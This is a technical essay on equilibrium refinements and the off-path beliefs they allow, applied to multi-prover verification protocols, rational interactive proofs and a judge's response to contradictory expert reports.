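Under trembling-hand perfection, a player's mistake at one information set doesn't make a mistake at another more likely. Selten achieves this by assigning each information set to a separate agent, who has the player's payoffs but doesn't control the player's other moves. The test for perfection applies to these agents. A prover who sees an opponent make a mistake therefore still expects that opponent to follow its equilibrium strategy for the rest of the game.

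Bob's plan to challenge module 1 passes this test. If Alice's mistake rates are ε and ε², with ε below 1, challenging module 1 gives him a higher payoff than challenging module 2 for every ε in the sequence, not just in the limit. If the rates are swapped, challenging module 2 gives him the higher payoff. Trembling-hand perfection therefore also allows both challenges.

Selten's condition is slightly stronger than Kreps and Wilson's because it requires strategies to be optimal while mistakes still have some probability, whereas sequential equilibrium requires this only in the limit. Suppose Bob could also make a staked challenge to module 1, which pays him 1 if the module has an error and costs him 1 if it doesn't. At p = 1 this pays as much as the ordinary challenge, so a sequential equilibrium can include it. But as long as Alice has any chance of claiming *c*, p is below 1 and the staked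 challenge earns 2p − 1, which is less than p, so no perfect equilibrium includes it. The two concepts differ here only because the payoffs tie exactly at p = 1, and they would give the same result if a successful staked challenge paid 0.99 or 1.01.

Every perfect equilibrium is also sequential, since the mistakes that justify its strategies generate consistent beliefs. Van Damme reports that Kreps and Wilson proved the converse for generic games, a class that excludes special cases such as the tie above. Every perfect equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, but some subgame-perfect equilibria, such as the one in which Bob plans to decline, are neither sequential nor perfect.

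### Some mistakes, not all mistakes

Van Damme notes that both concepts require only that some sequence of mistakes support the strategies. The sequence doesn't have to resemble the mistakes real players make. A proof that Bob's plan is part of a sequential equilibrium therefore doesn't show that the plan would work against the mistakes Alice is likely to make.

If the plan had to be optimal for every sequence, this game would have no equilibrium. Challenging module 1 is not optimal if *c* is the more common mistake, challenging module 2 is not optimal if *b* is, and randomizing is not optimal in either case.

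The weaker requirement avoids this. Selten proves that every finite game with *perfect recall*, in which no player forgets what it has seen or done, has at least one perfect equilibrium. Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, so every such game also has a sequential equilibrium. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work on off-path beliefs often sought concepts that could analyse every game of this general kind. That aim makes sense for an economist studying a market, who has to take its rules as given. A protocol designer can choose the rules, and so can look for payments that make Bob's belief irrelevant.

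The game theorists Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed another way to cover all mistakes, which is to look for a *stable set* of equilibria instead of a single one. In their original definition, as van Damme gives it, a stable set is a minimal closed set of equilibria such that every version of the game with small enough mistakes has an equilibrium close to the set. In the two-module game, the stable set contains two equilibria, one for each challenge, because some mistakes favour the first challenge and others favour the second.

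Van Damme considers this kind of multiplicity natural. If a player's choice matters only against an irrational opponent, the best choice depends on how the opponent is irrational. A theory of rational play doesn't specify this, so he thinks the analyst should be content to "remain silent". That is reasonable for a theorist, but the verifier in the example still has to accept or reject Alice's claim.

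### What consistency rules out

Consistency does restrict beliefs when the player who deviates doesn't know the fact in question. Change the example so that chance puts the error in module 1 with probability 0.9 and in module 2 with probability 0.1. Alice knows that there is an error but not where it is. In equilibrium she withholds the program, but she might submit it by mistake, in which case the verifier asks Bob for a challenge. Alice's mistake rate ε has to be the same wherever the error is, because she can't tell the two cases apart. So

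p = 0.9ε / (0.9ε + 0.1ε) = 0.9.

Bob learns nothing about the location of the error from her mistake. Game theorists call this principle "no signaling what you don't know". Bob therefore challenges module 1 and has a 90% chance of finding the error.

*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) formulates a rule, *plain consistency*, that implies a version of this principle without referring to mistakes. Suppose a player's belief treats two parts of the strategy profile as independent, counting chance's moves as a strategy, and the player then learns something about each part. The player must update its beliefs about each part separately. If Bayes' rule works for one part, the player must use it there, even if what it learned about the other part had probability zero. In the example, Bob learns that Alice submitted the program, an event that had probability zero. He learns nothing about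 the chance move, so he must keep its original odds.

Watson wants a rule of this kind partly because finding suitable sequences of mistakes is cumbersome in complex games. Sequential equilibrium is also not defined for games with infinitely many actions, which are common in economics. For finite games, Watson shows that plain consistency is weaker than Kreps and Wilson's condition, so sequential equilibrium excludes every belief that plain consistency excludes.

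Excluding a belief can change what happens on-path. In one of Watson's examples, a state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and player 1 chooses a test of the state without having seen it. Player 2 sees which test it is and how it comes out, and then decides whether to approve a project. Approval pays player 2 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0, and refusal pays 0. Player 1 wants approval in both states. The best test for player 1 always comes out positive in state 1, and does so half the time in state 0. After a positive result, the probability of state 1 is

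0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3.

Approval then pays player 2 an average of 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, which is just enough to make approval a best response.

If beliefs have to follow Bayes' rule only on the equilibrium path, the game has another equilibrium in which player 1 chooses a perfectly accurate test. Player 1 doesn't switch to the more favourable test, because player 2 would take the switch as proof that the state is 0. But player 1 doesn't know the state, so the choice of test can't be evidence about it. Plain consistency excludes this belief, and so does sequential equilibrium in a version of the game with finitely many tests. This might be a drawback for a truth-finding protocol, because the excluded equilibrium is the one that reveals the state.

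Plain consistency also prevents a player from changing its belief about one opponent because a different opponent did something unexpected. In another game of Watson's, player 3 expects player 1 to choose *c* rather than *b*. After either choice, player 3 gets to move only if player 2 does something unexpected. Player 3 must then revise its belief about player 2, but it has learned nothing that distinguishes *b* from *c*. It must therefore still believe that, if player 1 chose one of those two, the choice was *c*.

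None of this restricts Bob in the original two-module game, where Alice herself chooses which error to hide. It doesn't restrict him either if chance places the error but Alice sees where it is. Her mistake rate can then be ε² when the error is in module 1 and ε when it is in module 2, so that

p = 0.9ε² / (0.9ε² + 0.1ε),

which tends to 0 even though the error is in module 1 nine times out of ten. A debate usually resembles this last version, since the point of questioning the provers is that they know more than the verifier. A deviation by a prover who knows where the error is therefore leaves Bob's belief as open as before.

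### Beliefs that no strategy profile could produce

Chen and colleagues call the consistency condition "somewhat artificial", and van Damme reports that Kreps and Wilson had doubts about it themselves. Kreps and Wilson's intuitive account explains beliefs without appealing to mistakes. A player who reaches an information set that the equilibrium rules out forms a new hypothesis about the strategies everyone has been using, and applies Bayes' rule to it. Beliefs that can arise this way are *structurally consistent*. Kreps and Wilson claimed that all consistent beliefs are structurally consistent, but *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) gives a counterexample.

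An example with three provers shows how the two conditions can differ. Alice and Bob each give either the expected answer or an unexpected one, and Carol learns that at least one of them gave an unexpected answer. If Alice and Bob each err independently with probability ε, the probability that only Alice erred is ε(1 − ε), the same as for only Bob, and the probability that both erred is ε². As ε approaches 0, the probabilities Carol assigns tend to ½ that only Alice erred, ½ that only Bob did, and 0 that both did.

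No single pair of independent strategies produces this belief. For Carol to suspect each of them, each must err with positive probability, so both err together with positive probability too. If each errs 10% of the time, for example, the probability that both erred, given that at least one did, is 0.01/0.19, or about 5%.

Kreps and Ramey show that the difficulty disappears if a player may combine several hypotheses. Carol could give probability ½ to the hypothesis that Alice always errs and Bob never does, and ½ to the reverse. But this makes Alice's and Bob's behaviour correlated, since each errs exactly when the other does not. Kreps and Ramey add that if we allow this kind of correlation, other kinds might seem reasonable too, including some that consistency doesn't allow.

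In Carol's case, consistency requires her to assign probability zero to Alice and Bob both having erred, because two independent mistakes become vanishingly rare compared with one. This is hard to defend if they are copies of the same model, since whatever misled one may well have misled the other. A designer who relies on consistent beliefs therefore assumes that the provers' mistakes are independent, which is an empirical question.

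Kreps and Ramey also identify a problem with structural consistency itself. A player explains the surprise by supposing that its opponents have not been following the equilibrium, but chooses its next move by supposing that they will follow it from now on. Van Damme says that the two assumptions are compatible in games with a stage structure, where the past can be separated from the future. A debate in rounds normally has this structure. In other games, a past deviation can automatically involve a future one, so the assumptions may contradict each other. Van Damme concludes that structural consistency is not a compelling requirement and that its conflict with consistency shouldn't bother anyone.

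### Would a stricter refinement settle the example?

Bob doesn't know which mistake is more likely, so a theory of mistakes might solve his problem. Roger Myerson, another game theorist, argued that players try harder to avoid mistakes that harm them more. His *proper equilibrium* is a limit, as ε tends to 0, of fully mixed profiles in which each player plays a worse strategy with at most ε times the probability of any better one.

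Suppose Bob plans to challenge module 1. Claiming *b* would then get Alice 0 and claiming *c* would get her 1, so *b* is the worse mistake and p must tend to 0. But at p = 0, Bob should challenge module 2. If he plans to do that, *c* becomes the worse mistake, p tends to 1, and he should challenge module 1 instead. In the only proper equilibrium, p is ½ and Bob challenges each module with probability ½. This determines his strategy, but the verifier still accepts a false claim half the time after either surprise.

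Different payments can determine which module Bob challenges without making the verdict reliable. Suppose Alice got 1 for claim *b* and 0 for claim *c* whatever Bob did. Then *c* would always be the worse mistake for her, p would tend to 1, and Bob would challenge module 1. The verifier would accept every unexpected *c*. Myerson's assumption may also be wrong for a given prover. If Alice makes a false claim because she has misread a module, the probability of that mistake may depend little on how much it lowers her payment.

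The *intuitive criterion* of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps restricts beliefs after a surprise according to who could have gained from it. It applies to games in which one player has private information, called its *type*, and sends a message to another. If an unexpected message is certain to leave some type worse off than in equilibrium, the receiver should give that type probability zero.

In the example, suppose chance places the error and Alice sees where it is. She can admit the error and get 2, or submit the program. If submitting earns her at most 1 wherever the error is, she is certain to do worse than by admitting it, so the criterion excludes both modules and leaves Bob with no belief. If an undetected error in module 2 would instead earn her 3, the criterion excludes only module 1, so Bob challenges module 2. If Alice then submits by mistake when the error is in module 1, the verifier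 accepts the program.

The intuitive criterion can therefore help Bob decide which module to suspect only if some false claim might be profitable. A designer normally wants payments that make every false claim unprofitable, and with such payments the criterion doesn't help him decide.

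## Does it help to require that beliefs not matter?

Bob's plan in the two-module game could be part of a sequential equilibrium because some belief supported it, even though another equally consistent belief would have made it a mistake. Chen and colleagues define a stricter standard, *strong sequential rationality*, under which a prover's plan at an off-path information set must be optimal whatever the prover believes there. At on-path information sets, beliefs still come from Bayes' rule. A strategy profile that meets this standard is a *strong sequential equilibrium*.

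Even an information set with two histories allows infinitely many beliefs, but nobody has to check them all. Suppose the prover gives probabilities p₁, …, pₘ to the histories h₁, …, hₘ. Its expected payoff from a plan s is

p₁u(s | h₁) + … + pₘu(s | hₘ).

If s does at least as well as every alternative at each history, it also does so in every weighted average of those histories, and therefore under every belief. Conversely, a plan that is optimal under every belief must be optimal at each history, because a prover could be certain of any one of them. In the 2019 conference version, Chen and colleagues state the condition in terms of actions, requiring each player to have, off-path, a single action that is the best response to every history in the information set.

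### A demand on the protocol

The two-module game has no strong sequential equilibrium. In equilibrium the verifier never questions Bob, and Bob has no single plan that is best after each of the two false claims.

In the slides for a 2019 conference talk, Chen and colleagues concede that not every game has a strong sequential equilibrium, but they say a protocol designer can build games that do.

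In the example, the verifier can tell Bob which claim Alice made. This splits his information set into two, each with one history. Bob then challenges module 1 after *b* and module 2 after *c*, and the verifier rejects both false claims. When every information set has only one history, strong sequential equilibrium is the same as subgame perfection, and backward induction finds it. The original protocol lacked an equilibrium because of a fault in its design, which was that Bob needed to know which claim Alice had made and was not told.

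Some protocols have to withhold information, though. The private colouring test from the first section works only because neither prover knows what the verifier asked the other. A designer who can't reveal the claim might change the payments instead. Suppose Bob can also ask the verifier to check a module at random, and gets 3 if the check finds an error and 0 otherwise. After either false claim, this earns him 1.5 on average, more than the 1 he gets for naming the right module. The random check is now his best move at both histories, and the game has a strong sequential equilibrium. But the check misses the error half the time, and the verifier then accepts a false claim. The condition makes Bob's move predictable, but the designer still has to make sure that the move leads to the right verdict.

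### How hard it is to check

Every strong sequential equilibrium is part of a sequential equilibrium. To prove this, Chen and colleagues suppose that wherever a player's strategy leaves some actions unused, the player picks one of them by mistake with total probability ε, split evenly among them. A history that takes k mistakes then has a probability of order εᵏ. As ε shrinks to zero, the belief at each off-path information set converges to one that puts all its probability on the histories that take the fewest mistakes. These beliefs are consistent by construction, and the players' plans are optimal under them because the plans are optimal under all beliefs.

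It is enough to test changes to a player's move at one information set at a time, rather than every alternative plan. At off-path sets, each change must be tested for each history in the set. Suppose a prover could gain at some off-path history by changing several of its moves. Working back from the end of the game, we already know that its original plan is optimal at every later history. The prover can therefore return to its original moves after the first change without losing anything, so the first change alone must produce a gain.

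With this test, a computer can decide whether a given profile is a strong sequential equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. The older refinements are harder to check. *New Results on the Verification of Nash Refinements for Extensive–Form Games* (Gatti and Panozzo, 2012) gives a polynomial method for sequential equilibrium, but it requires the beliefs as well as the strategies. *The computational complexity of trembling hand perfection and other equilibrium refinements* (Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, 2010) shows that the problem is NP-hard if the computer gets only the strategies and the game has three or more players. In that case, no polynomial method exists unless every problem in NP has one.

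Trembling-hand perfection is NP-hard to check too, and *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (Miltersen, 2008) gives a short proof. The proof starts with any three-player game with simultaneous moves and lets each player opt out. If anyone opts out, player 1 gets a fixed amount r. Players 2 and 3 always get 0. Everyone opting out is a Nash equilibrium, since no player can change the outcome alone. Whether it is trembling-hand perfect depends on what happens if players 2 and 3 both stay in by mistake. It is perfect if some combination of their strategies would hold player 1 below r, because mistakes of that kind justify opting out, but not if player 1 could always get more than r. Deciding which of these is true is NP-hard.

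Checking strong sequential rationality in Miltersen's game doesn't require this search, because every player's information set is on-path and it is enough to check for Nash equilibrium. But as in a public debate, the written-out game tree may be exponentially large, so even this fast check may take too long for a real protocol.

### Bad equilibria that no prover can leave alone

Ignoring mistakes at on-path information sets has a cost. Suppose a program contains an error, and the verifier privately asks Alice and Bob at the same time whether they have found one. It rejects the program only if both report the error. The payments, with Alice's first, are these:

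| | Bob reports | Bob stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice stays silent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both stay silent, neither can gain by reporting alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and in it the verifier accepts a faulty program. It is also a strong sequential equilibrium. Because the verifier always asks both questions, there are no off-path information sets where the stronger condition would add a requirement.

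Trembling-hand perfection excludes this equilibrium. If Bob reports by mistake with probability ε, Alice gets ε by reporting and 0 by staying silent. Silence is *weakly dominated*, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Miltersen notes that in two-player games, an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect exactly when no player's strategy is weakly dominated. So strong sequential equilibrium does not imply trembling-hand perfection, and the two-module game shows that trembling-hand perfection does not imply strong sequential equilibrium either.

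Chen and colleagues deal with such cases by comparing equilibria, since the provers can't leave a bad one by deviating alone. They compare them on *subforms*, a concept from Kreps and Wilson. A subform consists of an information set and everything that can follow it, provided it contains all of every information set it touches. Unlike a subgame, it can start from several histories. For example, Bob's information set in the original two-module game starts a subform but not a subgame.

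A *dominant* strong sequential equilibrium must pass a test on every subform, starting with the smallest: each prover who moves there must get at least as high a payoff as in any other strong sequential equilibrium that has passed on the smaller subforms. In the game above, both provers get 1 from reporting and 0 from silence, so only the equilibrium in which both report is dominant.

This condition also requires the designer to ensure that a dominant equilibrium exists. If one equilibrium gave Alice 2 and Bob 1 and another gave Alice 1 and Bob 2, neither would be dominant. Dominance doesn't guarantee trembling-hand perfection either, because it can't separate equilibria with the same payoffs. Suppose reporting always gives a prover 1, and Alice also gets 1 for staying silent if Bob reports. Bob reports in every equilibrium, so Alice may stay silent in a dominant one, even though silence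 would give her less than reporting if Bob failed to report.

Chen and colleagues use this kind of equilibrium to define a correct protocol, or *non-cooperative rational interactive proof*. They assume that each prover maximizes its own payment, and also that the provers settle on the equilibrium that suits all of them best, even though they can't communicate once the protocol begins.

### Paying for a proof too long to read

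In the 3-colouring game from the first section, the second prover sees the whole colouring, so every information set has one history and backward induction is enough. The main building block for harder questions uses private messages. It handles *NEXP*, the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. An example is whether a network with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points is 3-colourable, given only a short program that computes which points share an edge.

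Alice answers "yes" or "no", and the verifier adopts her answer. If she says "no", the protocol ends and she and Bob get ½ each. If she says "yes", the verifier questions both of them privately in a classic two-prover test. Each gets 1 if they pass and −1 if they fail.

Suppose the right answer is "no". Whatever the provers do, they pass the test with probability at most 1/3, so a false "yes" earns Alice at most

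⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−1) = −⅓.

If the right answer is "no", Alice does better to say "no" and take ½. If the right answer is "yes", honest provers pass with certainty and get 1 each, so she does better to say "yes". If honest provers passed with probability only 2/3, the usual minimum for completeness, a true "yes" would earn Alice ⅓ and she would prefer to say "no".

A false "yes" therefore costs Alice at least ½ + ⅓ = 5/6, while a false "no" costs her 1 − ½ = ½. The 5/6 minimum holds only for a false "yes", though Chen and colleagues state that any wrong answer costs both provers at least that much. The error doesn't affect their general results, which require only some fixed minimum loss. Paying ⅓ for "no" instead of ½ would make both losses ⅔.

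A small version of this protocol shows why it needs the dominance condition. In this version, one round of the private colouring test replaces the two-prover test, and each prover is paid 0.9 for a "no". If the network has m edges and no valid colouring, the provers fail with probability at least 1/(2m), so a false "yes" earns at most 1 − 1/m. The 0.9 payment therefore deters a false "yes" for up to nine edges, assuming for now that the provers always trust the announced odds of the verifier's random draws.

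Now take a triangle, which has a valid colouring. Suppose Bob plans to say red for the first two points and blue for the third. If the verifier asks Alice about the edge between the two red points, she has to name different colours. She says red for the first point and green for the second, so they pass only if the verifier asks Bob about the first. On the other two edges her answers match Bob's, so they pass. Their overall chance of passing would be 5/6, for an expected payoff of 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3, so Alice says "no" and takes 0.9.

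The verdict is wrong, but neither prover can do better by changing strategy alone. Alice can't match Bob at both red points. If Bob changed the second point to green, he would start matching Alice on one of the two edges that meet there but stop matching her on the other. The dominance condition excludes this equilibrium because the provers would pass every time and get 1 each with a valid colouring.

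### How much a wrong answer costs

An equilibrium analysis treats a loss of a billionth of a dollar as a sufficient reason to be honest. Real provers may not care about such amounts, so Chen and colleagues measure how much is at stake. Let s* be a dominant strong sequential equilibrium, and let s′ be any profile that leads to a wrong answer. The protocol has a *utility gap* of α if play under s′ reaches some subform H in which a prover j has deviated from s* and

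uⱼ(s* inside H, s′ outside H) − uⱼ(s′) > 1/α.

A larger α thus gives a weaker guarantee. In the protocol for NEXP, the smallest loss is ½ rather than 5/6, so its gap is slightly above 2, not the stated 6/5.

The 3-colouring game shows why the definition applies within subforms. Suppose the network has no valid colouring, Alice sends a false one, and Bob agrees with it. Alice gets $2, more than the $1 for an honest "no", and the verifier pays out $3 in total instead of $1. The only loss is in the subform after the false colouring, where Bob gets $1 but could have earned $2 by objecting. In their slides, Chen and colleagues use a harsher version in which a prover caught lying loses $1 instead of getting nothing. This makes lying riskier for Alice, but Bob still gives up only $1 by agreeing.

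The formula compares s′ with a profile in which all the provers in the subform switch to s*, but a single prover may be unable to avoid the resulting loss by switching alone. Suppose the right answer to an NEXP question is "yes", but Alice says "no" and Bob plans to answer the test so badly that they would certainly fail. Alice gets ½ for saying "no" and would get 1 if both switched to s*, so by the definition she loses ½. If she switched alone, she would get −1. Chen and colleagues say that provers won't deviate as long as they care about losses of 1/α, but this assumes that the provers expect one another to play the dominant equilibrium.

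### What such protocols can settle

For harder problems, the verifier can use NEXP questions as steps in a longer computation. Alice sends her final answer and her answers to all the NEXP questions, and the verifier runs the computation using her NEXP answers. If the result contradicts her final answer, she gets −1. Otherwise the verifier picks one of the NEXP questions at random and asks two more provers, Bob and Carol, using the protocol for NEXP. Alice gets 1 if their answer agrees with hers and 0 if it doesn't.

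With 100 sub-questions, one lie costs Alice 0.01 on average. If Bob and Carol plan to answer one sub-question wrongly, they lose at least ½ when the verifier picks it, or at least 0.005 on average. The verifier could raise Alice's average loss from a lie to 1 by multiplying her payments by 100, if it had the money.

A lie by Alice can change later sub-questions, so the verifier may ask Bob and Carol a question that never arises in equilibrium. They don't have to work out how it arose, because the verifier tells both of them the question, much as it told Bob about Alice's claim in the repaired two-module game, and each question starts its own subform. The dominance condition requires good play in all of these subforms. Without this condition, Bob and Carol might plan to answer off-path questions falsely. Alice could then lose money by switching from lies to the truth, because they would contradict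 her true answers.

Chen and colleagues determine exactly which questions protocols with a given utility gap can settle:

| Utility gap | Questions the protocols can settle |
|---|---|
| a constant | those a polynomial-time computer could answer if it could look up the answers to a fixed number of NEXP questions |
| polynomial in the length of the question | the same, but with polynomially many lookups, each of which may depend on earlier answers |
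| exponential in the length of the question | those an exponential-time computer could answer by looking up the answers to NEXP questions of polynomial length |

They compare this with an earlier model, from Chen, McCauley and Singh's *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, in which the provers work together to maximize their total payment. The two models are equally powerful when the gap is constant or exponential. With a polynomial gap, separately paid provers are at least as powerful, because they make follow-up questions possible. Provers in zero-sum games with hidden moves can settle only *EXP*, the questions a computer can answer alone in exponential time.

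To prove that the protocols can't do more than the table lists, Chen and colleagues have to trace a game tree that may be exponentially large. They shrink it by rounding the payments to about 8α levels and merging random outcomes whose payments round to the same level. This changes each prover's expected payment by less than 1/(4α), so a loss of 1/α is still at least 1/(2α) afterwards. The smaller tree helps with the proof but not with checking a real protocol, because the merging takes exponential time.

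An exponentially small reward gap between honesty and dishonesty is of little practical use, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In their construction, one prover writes out an entire conversation, and the verifier asks the other prover for a single message that would follow a randomly generated beginning. The comparison counts only if that beginning matches the real one. For a beginning 100 bits long, this happens less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. Honesty is still the best strategy, but its advantage is too small for a real prover to notice.

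### Beliefs about the verifier's secret questions

If the right answer to an NEXP question is "no", Alice never says "yes" in equilibrium, so every question in the two-prover test is off-path. An equilibrium must still specify how she and Bob would answer those questions. Strong sequential rationality requires their answers to be optimal under every belief, which, taken literally, includes beliefs about what the verifier privately asked the other prover.

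We can check this on the miniature protocol with four points, each joined to the other three. This network has six edges and no valid colouring with three colours, so a false "yes" earns at most 5/6, and Alice says "no", which earns 0.9. Suppose that in the test Bob answers first and Alice second, without hearing him. When the verifier asks Alice about an edge, her information set contains a history for each combination of the end Bob might have been asked about and the colour he might have named. If he was asked about the first end, she has to give it the same colour to pass, which is red at one history and blue at another. No answer is best at both histories, so under the literal definition the game has no strong sequential equilibrium.

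In their existence proof for NEXP, Chen and colleagues use a milder reading, in which Alice may be unsure which question Bob received, but his reply to each question is fixed by his strategy. The miniature protocol still fails under this reading. They consider only deterministic strategies, so Bob's strategy gives each of the four points one of three colours, and two points must share a colour, say red. If the verifier asks Alice about the edge between those two points, she has to name two different colours, so she can call only one of them red. Calling the first point red is best if the verifier asked Bob about the first, and calling the second red is best if it asked him about the second, so again no answer is best in both cases.

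Their test for NEXP is more elaborate. The verifier sends Alice a set of lines in a mathematical space, and she replies with a polynomial that gives a value at every point on them. It sends Bob one point on each line, and he gives the value there. Chen and colleagues argue that Alice's best reply is a polynomial that matches the answers Bob would give at every point on each line, so it doesn't matter which points he received.

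But the verifier must check more than agreement. Otherwise, Alice and Bob could settle on any suitable polynomial in advance and pass every time, even when the claim was false, which would contradict the 1/3 limit. So when the claim is false, answers that agree everywhere must fail some further check for many of the verifier's random choices. For some of those choices, Alice might do better with a different answer, as she would in the four-point network. The proof doesn't rule this out, and the proof is needed exactly when the claim is false, since after a true "yes" the questions are on-path.

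In their slides, Chen and colleagues say that the players form beliefs about chance moves in the standard way. This would avoid the problem, because the verifier's draws would keep their announced odds even after a surprise. The rule is sensible, since Alice's unexpected "yes" can't have influenced coins that the verifier tossed afterwards. Watson's plain consistency has the same effect. But the slides' rule contradicts the formal definition, which allows any distribution over the histories.

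With announced odds, and with Bob's replies taken from his strategy, existence is easy to prove. Alice and Bob get identical payments, so consider a pair of plans that gives them the highest possible chance of passing the test. If either could gain by changing an answer to some question, the change would raise their overall chance, because every question has positive probability once the test begins. Their chance is already the highest possible, so each answer must be a best response. This argument works whether the claim is true or false, and no other pair of plans pays either prover more from the test as a whole.

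The corrected argument makes little use of strong sequential rationality. The only possible surprise before the test is that Alice has said "yes", and Bob learns this as soon as the verifier questions him. The test therefore starts a proper subgame, so subgame perfection and a comparison of payments are enough. Strong sequential rationality matters when a surprise has several explanations, as in the two-module game. In such cases, a designer has to reveal more or find payments that make one reply best under every explanation.

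### The verdict after a deviation

Even with the definition repaired, the theorem applies only if the provers play a dominant equilibrium. If they deviate, the verdict depends on the verifier's fixed rule. In the protocol for NEXP, that rule is to output Alice's first answer whatever happens later. If she falsely says "yes" and then fails the test, the verifier fines both provers and still outputs "yes".

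An easy improvement would be for the verifier to output "no" whenever the provers fail the test. The payments stay the same, so the provers' incentives don't change, and a true "yes" from honest provers still passes with certainty. A false "yes" would now survive with probability at most 1/3, whatever strategies the provers use, so the protocol would have an all-prover certificate for this kind of error. The verifier would still accept every false "no", because it never tests a "no" and relies only on Alice's interest in the larger payment to prevent a false one.

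Like the older refinements, strong sequential rationality assumes that a prover who has deviated will follow the equilibrium from then on. Suppose Alice unexpectedly makes a false claim, and Bob can see exactly what it is. If he lets it pass, the verifier accepts it and he gets 0. If he challenges it, Alice can concede, which gives her 0 and Bob 1, or contest the challenge, which gives her −1 and Bob −3. Conceding is better for her, so Bob challenges the claim in the only strong sequential equilibrium.

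But Alice has already done one thing that made no sense for her. If Bob gives probability q to her contesting the challenge as well, he expects

(1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q,

which is negative when q is above ¼. He would then stay silent, and the verifier would accept the false claim. Bob knows the whole history here, so stronger conditions on his beliefs about the past can't help. The designer would have to pay him for a correct challenge however Alice responded to it.

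## What should a judge conclude when provers contradict each other unexpectedly?

So far the verifier has followed an announced rule, and the off-path beliefs have been the provers'. A human judge usually has no such rule, and instead listens, forms a belief, and gives whichever verdict then looks best. Economists call this *cheap talk*, meaning that sending a message doesn't itself change anyone's payoff, nobody can verify the messages, and the listener can't commit to a response in advance.

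### Two reports that cannot both be true

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true (state 1) or false (state 0). Alice and Bob both know which it is, and each privately reports 1 or 0 to the judge. In the proposed equilibrium, both tell the truth and the judge adopts the answer they agree on. But suppose Alice reports 1 and Bob reports 0. These reports have probability zero in both states under the equilibrium, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0 and doesn't determine what the judge should believe.

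Now let the provers make independent mistakes, Alice at rate e₁ and Bob at rate e₂. Either the claim is true and Bob erred, or it is false and Alice erred. The judge's belief that it is true is

e₂(1 − e₁) / [e₂(1 − e₁) + e₁(1 − e₂)],

which is close to e₂/(e₁ + e₂) when both rates are small. If each prover errs once in 1,000 reports, the belief is ½. If Alice errs once in 100 and Bob once in 10,000, it is about 0.01. A judge who knows only that both rates lie somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 could therefore hold any belief from about 0.01 to 0.99.

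Agreement between provers is far more informative than contradiction. If two provers each have an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and their errors are independent, the odds that their matching reports are right are about a million to one. When the same two provers contradict each other, each report has a 50% chance of being right.

A track record would help, but it takes a long time to build. Two such provers contradict each other about once in 500 questions, so collecting 100 contradictions takes about 50,000 questions, and someone then has to find the right answer to each.

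Sequential equilibrium doesn't narrow the judge's choice of belief because, as in the two-module game, every belief from 0 to 1 is consistent with some sequence of vanishing mistakes.

### Which lies can the judge's response deter?

The provers may also contradict each other because one of them is lying. Suppose Alice gets a payoff of 1 if the judge accepts the claim and Bob gets a payoff of 1 if the judge rejects it, whether or not the claim is true. Let r be the probability that the judge accepts after Alice reports 1 and Bob reports 0.

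If the claim is false, Alice gets 0 by being honest and r by lying, so r must be 0 to deter her from lying. If the claim is true, Bob gets 0 by being honest and 1 − r by lying, so r must be 1 to deter him. No response r from the judge deters both, so truth-telling is not an equilibrium, whatever the judge believes.

A longer debate would not help. Fix any strategy for the judge, with as many rounds and private questions as you like. Alice's and Bob's payoffs always add up to 1, so the value argument for zero-sum games applies. If the judge has no evidence except the provers' words, they face exactly the same game when the claim is true as when it is false. In equilibrium the judge accepts with the same probability v in both cases, and is right with probability

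½v + ½(1 − v) = ½.

The result also covers judges who commit to a rule. The debates of Irving and colleagues are an exception because their judge can check the last step, so a false claim and a true one lead to different games.

The judge's problem is easier if both provers want the claim accepted, because the judge can then reject whenever they disagree. Under that rule, a prover gains nothing by lying alone about a false claim and hurts itself by denying a true one alone. Rejecting is also reasonable if provers err more often in their own favour. If each prover wrongly reports 1 for one in 100 false claims and wrongly reports 0 for one in 1,000 true ones, the judge's belief in the claim after a contradiction is about 0.09.

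This rule deters a prover only from lying alone, since two provers who both vouch for a false claim never contradict each other. It is also fragile. When the claim is false, Alice gets 0 whether she lies or not, so even a slight chance that Bob reports 1 by mistake makes lying worthwhile. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, subtracting 0.002 from both provers' payoffs for every contradiction is enough to make honesty strictly better.

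### Experts who want to move the judge only so far

In most economic models of expert advice, what the experts want depends on the facts, which gives the judge more options. For example, a department head may want a budget somewhat larger than the work needs, but not an unlimited one.

Suppose a project needs 10 million, but Alice wants the judge to adopt 13 and Bob wants 15. Both know the need and report it at the same time, and the judge adopts the smaller figure. If Alice reports 13 and Bob honestly reports 10, the judge adopts 10. If she reports 7, the judge adopts 7, which is further from what she wants. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, credit this observation to Vijay Krishna and John Morgan. The judge's rule rests on the belief that the higher report is always the false one.

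The rule stops working if the experts speak in turn. Bob hears Alice say 13 and has no reason to correct her, since he wants even more. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) find that sequential consultation has no equilibrium in which the judge always learns the truth. In their model, a second expert is always worth consulting if biased in the opposite direction from the first, but never if biased in the same direction. When the biases are opposite, allowing rebuttals can reveal everything. The coin-toss result above doesn't contradict this, because it assumes provers who want the same verdict whatever the facts.

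Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for truth-telling to be an equilibrium when two experts report simultaneously. Both experts observe the state perfectly, and each wants the policy to equal the state plus a fixed bias. An expert's loss is the squared distance from that ideal. After two incompatible reports, the judge may hold any belief about the state. The condition is that, for every pair of incompatible reports, the judge has some policy under which the liar would not have gained, whichever expert lied.

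Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 10, and Alice wants a policy 2 points above the truth while Bob wants one 2 points below it. Alice reports 6 and Bob reports 5. If the truth is 5, Alice has lied, and she gains from any policy between 5 and 9. If the truth is 6, Bob has lied, and he gains from any policy between 2 and 6. To deter both lies, the judge has to choose a policy of at most 2 or at least 9.

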